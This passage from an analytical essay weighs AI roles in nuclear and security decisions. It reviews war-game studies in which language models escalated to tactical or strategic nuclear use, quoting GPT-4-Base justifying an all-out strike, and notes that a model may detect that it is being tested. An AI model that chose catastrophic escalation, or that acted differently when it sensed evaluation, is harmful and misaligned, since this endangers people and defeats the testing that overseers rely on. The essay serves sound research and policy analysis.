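Hayes fears that the precise-looking figures could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. That is possible, but he offers no evidence of how presidents interpret them. More important for the comparison with AI, the estimate measures whether crews carry out an order, not whether an officer can recognise a false warning, as Petrov did. A crew that stopped to question a valid order would lower the score.

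The historical record is too short to demonstrate that human judgement is safe. No state has launched a nuclear attack by mistake in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949. If each year counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of 3/77, or about 4% a year. A risk anywhere near that high would be alarming, and the bound is only rough because the years were neither independent nor alike. Because the record is so short and comes from people using the warning systems of their time, it can't serve as a precise standard for a machine to meet.

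Testers can give a model a million simulated warnings, resetting it after each one and changing a single detail at a time, whereas an officer soon tires and knows that the warnings are simulated. But a model may also detect that it is being tested, and the tests cover only situations that somebody thought to simulate.

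## What role to give AI in security decisions

No test covers every situation, so an agency also has to limit the damage from the errors its tests miss, largely by choosing what a system may do. An image-recognition model is far less dangerous when it ranks satellite photographs for an analyst than when it aims a weapon, even if its error rate on unfamiliar inputs is the same.

### Five roles compared

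| Role | How often inputs are unfamiliar | Whether errors can be undone | Time for a person to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting data | Seldom in routine work, more often when an opponent fields new equipment | Usually, if the agency keeps the originals and samples what the program rejected | Hours or days |
| Raising alerts | Often in the cases that matter, because real attacks are rare and vary | A false alarm can be, until someone acts on it, but a missed attack can't | Under a minute to half an hour for missiles |
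| Forecasting events | Seldom for elections or prices, often in a crisis | Usually, because the forecaster can revise the number | Days or months |
| Recommending options | Often, because leaders need advice most when routine fails | Until someone carries out the option | Minutes to days |
| Acting alone | As often as in the task concerned | Disconnecting a computer can be, firing a missile can't | None |

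These ratings are judgements, and cases within a role differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists eight uses of AI in nuclear forces, from weapons research and maintenance to directing the forces. The participants considered research less risky and thought that support for leaders' decisions could be extremely risky. The report also warns of function creep, in which a support tool gradually takes on more sensitive work without a new review. For example, when an analyst is too busy to open every image, a program that ranks them by urgency already determines which ones the analyst sees.

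For a system that acts alone, the costs of its two possible errors determine how sure it has to be. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, L the loss from ignoring a real attack and C the loss from acting on a false one. Acting is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

This is the rule for when a model should answer rather than abstain, applied to different stakes. Suppose that disconnecting a laptop by mistake loses one hour of work and ignoring an intruder loses 1,000 hours. A program should disconnect the laptop whenever the chance of an intrusion exceeds 0.1%, so automatic action makes sense even if most of its alarms are false. But if a mistaken nuclear launch is 1,000 times as bad as a delayed response to a real attack, the threshold for launching is 99.9%. With the invented warning system in the previous section, the chance that an attack was real reached only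 91% in a crisis. The rule also needs a trustworthy estimate of the probability, and a system's stated confidence is least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs.

The time available for checking depends partly on policy. A state that plans to launch before enemy warheads land has to decide within minutes, while one that expects enough of its weapons to survive can wait. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes an extreme case from the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

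AI may shorten that time indirectly. According to Su and colleagues, experts in several nuclear-armed states fear that AI-assisted sensors will help an enemy find submarines and mobile launchers. A state that loses confidence that its weapons will stay hidden may adopt a faster launch policy. An adversary's use of AI to sort sensor data could then leave a government with less time to check its own warnings.

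### Language models in simulated crises

Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a specialised AI adviser, which pushes developers towards language models trained on general text. Researchers have tested such models in war games.

Two early studies are now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of rival states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and that most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that aligns a model with human preferences, justified one full nuclear attack by writing, "I just want to have peace in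 the world."

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how AI models and 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

The reports that AI chose nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises are based on *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

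The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions, but Payne ranked the actions on a numerical scale. Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force, started at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic strikes at 850. All-out strategic war was 1,000. The table gives the share of a model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level (12 against other models, and both sides of the game against itself):

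| Model | Signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In simulated crises between AI models, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, also 95%, as Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) was right that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but this doesn't mean they chose them 95% of the time.

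Nuclear use looks more common when measured by the share of games than by the share of choices. The games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9³¹). *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that tactical nuclear strikes on military facilities and more severe actions together made up at most 11% of any model's actions. A single such choice in a real crisis would be a catastrophe, so the share of games that include one also matters.

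### What pushed the models to escalate

The critique's main objection concerns the accidents Payne included to represent miscommunication and technical failure. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, never a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three cases of all-out war. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a wider campaign of tactical strikes, so its 14% in the table is the result of accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war, in the third case.

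The accidents also affect the evidence on how well the models predicted each other's actions. In one game, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat from GPT-5.2 just before all-out war. GPT-5.2 had apparently chosen a threat, which an accident then turned into an attack. Payne lists this as a serious misjudgement, but Gemini's prediction was better than the outcome suggests.

The game also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side with the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, a player was told that the opportunity might not come again, and the profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. These conditions make it less surprising that none of the models chose any of the eight concessions in about 650 moves.

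Payne responds to the concern about role profiles by pointing out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show how much of the overall escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. The study had no human players, who might have escalated under the same rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) is better designed to answer that question because it gives models the same briefings and options as human participants and compares the severity of their choices.

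Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games show how language models behave, but not how a war between human-led states would unfold. They suggest that the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would. The private discussions in which officials express doubts seldom reach the web.

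If that is right, nuclear use is far more common in the models' training data than in history, where no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A model could learn the written material perfectly and still greatly overestimate how often states use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that their explanation is uncertain. Researchers could test it by comparing models that are identical except that some were trained on more writing about restraint and ways of ending wars.

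Payne's most useful result for choosing a role is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In games with no stated time limit, it lost all four matches against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its appearances. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight matches and used them every time. The median of its most severe action per game rose from 175 to 900. An agency that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it the most cautious of the three models.

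This is a clear example of behaviour that changes with conditions, although the numbers are small. The deadline games also had different storylines, and Payne says he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. The models in the study are no longer the best available, but its method still applies to current ones. Anyone who tests a crisis adviser should vary the deadline while keeping everything else the same.

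### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is easier to test than crisis advice because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Researchers usually score forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

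*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news and combines several forecasts from language models. Its developers compared it with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, on questions from a public test called ForecastBench. The system's results were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. On one set of questions, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111 and the best earlier language-model system scored 0.133 (lower scores are better).

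That comparison comes from the system's makers, who call ForecastBench relatively easy. On a harder set of questions from active prediction markets, their system was less accurate than the market prices, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. So by November 2025 an AI system could match very skilled people on ordinary questions about world events, and it could add information to a good human forecast. The models have improved since then, so this is a cautious estimate of what they can do on such questions.

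It is much weaker evidence for forecasts of a nuclear attack, because the score barely registers errors about rare events. If an event's true probability is p and someone always forecasts f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe in a given year is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. This tenfold error adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the forecaster's expected Brier score. The gap between the superforecasters and the earlier AI system was 0.022, about 270 times as large. A system could therefore rank among the best forecasters and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of the event its users fear most.

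An intelligence service can use AI forecasts more safely for questions that come up often, such as whether a parliament will approve an arms sale or whether a military exercise will end on schedule. The service can compare the forecasts with what happened and stop relying on the system if its record gets worse. A good record on these questions would not justify relying on the system's estimate of whether an adversary is about to attack.

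### Why a human check may not catch the error

Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person has to approve what a machine proposes. The protection this gives depends on how many of the machine's errors the person catches:

remaining error rate = machine's error rate × (1 − share of its errors caught)

Suppose that a machine is wrong on 1% of familiar inputs and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors. Only 0.2% remain. On unfamiliar inputs the machine is wrong 40% of the time, and the reviewer, who is short of time and has no other information, catches 30% of the errors. That leaves 28%. If the same person would have been wrong only 25% of the time without the machine, the advice has made the decisions worse. (The formula also leaves out cases where a reviewer overrules a correct machine.)

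Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite grounds to doubt it, show that such losses can happen. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. Participants with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed about 3% of them. When fully reliable instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, participants followed the aid about 65% of the time. The participants were not military professionals, so these rates should not be applied directly to warning officers.

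*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries used human or AI advice on an identification task in a security setting. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore be worse than none, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

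*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. The researchers call this the first direct experimental evidence from a military population and conclude that training can reduce the risk. They want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. The result is encouraging, but an experiment can't reproduce the stress of a real missile warning.

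An organisation can also weaken a check that individuals would have carried out properly. According to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, Israel's military used a system called Lavender during the war in Gaza to flag suspected militants. Two sources told the Washington Post that the military had dropped a rule requiring two pieces of human intelligence to confirm each prediction. Israel's military has said that its analysts verify targets independently. If the sources are right, even alert officers had less independent evidence to check Lavender's predictions against.

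Under time pressure, too, a person can approve or reject the machine's answer but can hardly form a separate one. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide and no good way to ask other units.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop, and the finding may not apply to missile warning.

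The problem may get worse as machines improve. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an officer checks 20 cases a day, the officer meets an error about once every 50 working days. If the system made a tenth as many errors, the officer would get to practise catching one only about once every two years. Its users would still be safer on ordinary days, but less prepared for the unfamiliar case in which the system fails.

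Agencies can reduce these effects by having officers record their own judgement before they see the system's output, inserting known errors into routine work, and holding regular exercises with the system switched off. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the whole team of people and machines under realistic conditions, because a good model and a good officer may still perform badly together.

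### Keep it out, test it in support roles, or use it more widely

Scharre favours keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. According to Breaking Defense, he told the debate that driverless cars still cause deaths even though developers have plenty of driving data. He said that an error rate that might be tolerable on the road, or even in a conventional airstrike, is "nowhere near reliable enough" for nuclear command.

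Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, agrees with much of this but doubts that anyone can draw a clear boundary. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, considers language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions, yet expects them to influence those decisions anyway. A junior analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports about troop movements, and the chatbot's mistake could pass through several assessments and reach a president looking like a human judgement. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary networks feed into them. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

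Sources disagree somewhat about how far AI has already entered these systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into them, but the federation's March 2026 report describes AI as already part of some components. The two may define the systems differently, since maintenance software and sensor networks could be counted as part of them or not. A ban would be difficult to enforce if it didn't define what the systems include.

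The Federation of American Scientists takes a middle position, recommending that AI first be used for bounded tasks where failures are easier to manage, such as maintenance, sorting imagery and finding weaknesses in software. It wants a new review and new tests before any such tool moves closer to a decision. It also lists as an option a firm rule against giving AI authority to launch. Some participants argued that delay can be a safeguard, because slow human channels give diplomats time to talk and leaders time to reconsider.

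The reasons for this position fit the earlier evidence fairly well. A defender can test a proposed software repair and reverse it, and an engineer can inspect a part before replacing it. The position's main weakness is how it separates support from decision. If ten support tools all shape what a leader sees, the leader may have little left to decide, even if only humans can take the final step.

Mineiro and some military leaders argue for wider use of AI, mainly because computers process data faster than people. Shanahan reports that in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to speed up decisions, but that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Supporters can also point to the *Vincennes*, whose computer correctly tracked the airliner's climb while the crew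 reported a descent.

Faster processing can give leaders more time to decide. If a computer calculates a missile's path in one minute instead of five, a president gains four minutes to ask questions. But the gain disappears if planners respond by setting an earlier deadline, or if an adversary speeds up its own forces.

The critic on LessWrong suggests a different way to widen AI's role, as a check that can only block human decisions to escalate. Such a system could not start a war, but it might block a valid order, and an adversary who learned how to trigger the block could attack with less fear of retaliation. Its value would depend on whether it can recognise a mistaken order in a situation nobody has seen before, and there is no evidence that it can.

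### Rules and the Anthropic dispute

No binding treaty bars AI from nuclear decisions, but several governments have made political commitments to keep humans in control of them. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over such decisions in November 2024. According to Su and colleagues, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States also endorsed a document to similar effect at an international summit that year.

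These commitments leave much undefined. The word "informing" in the 2022 promise could cover warning systems and intelligence analysis, but Shanahan notes that the text does not mention AI. The American political declaration on military AI originally contained similar wording, which was removed before publication. Su and colleagues report that states agree on human control in general but do not define which steps it covers. A government could keep its promise by having a president approve a recommendation produced entirely by machines.

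The main American rule for conventional weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a human does not have to approve each shot. It also requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and senior officials have to approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This is the right kind of testing, but officials still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

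In February 2026 that question led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Computer Weekly, Anthropic refused to allow its model to be used for mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and had set the company a deadline. Anthropic argued, among other things, that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight.

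Better evidence could answer the reliability argument but not the objection to surveillance, because a perfectly reliable system could do more harm to people's privacy than a poor one. The Pentagon's position also has a reasonable basis, because elected governments and their laws normally determine how armed forces fight, and a military tool is harder to depend on if its supplier can withdraw permission to use it. But a developer knows more than its customer about a model's training and failures. If it believes that a use exceeds what its tests support, it has good reason to refuse, just as an engine maker might refuse to certify an engine for untested conditions.

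The dispute concerned only some military uses. Computer Weekly reports that American forces were already using Claude every day, together with Maven. Military sources told the Washington Post that AI had turned weeks of planning into real-time operations during the American attacks on Iran. Such speed can help a commander, but it also gives staff less time to notice when the system has misjudged something unfamiliar.

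### Scharre's claim against the 2026 evidence

Scharre's statement that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" is the part of his claim that has weakened most, because GPT-6 Astra's game results contradict it as a general statement. Those results neither confirm nor refute his prediction that AI would fail in a nuclear crisis, where a system can't experiment freely.

His description of people as flexible fits Petrov but not the crew of the *Vincennes*. Neither people nor machines meet a standard of zero failures, so an agency can't use that standard to choose between them. It has to compare the errors people make on their own with the errors they make when they use the machine.

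Other parts of the argument do not depend on benchmark scores. There is still no record of a nuclear war to train or test a system on, and a clean peacetime record is still weak evidence of how a system would perform in a crisis. Scharre's warning about excessive trust may even become more important as models improve, since every year without a visible error gives officers another reason to stop checking.
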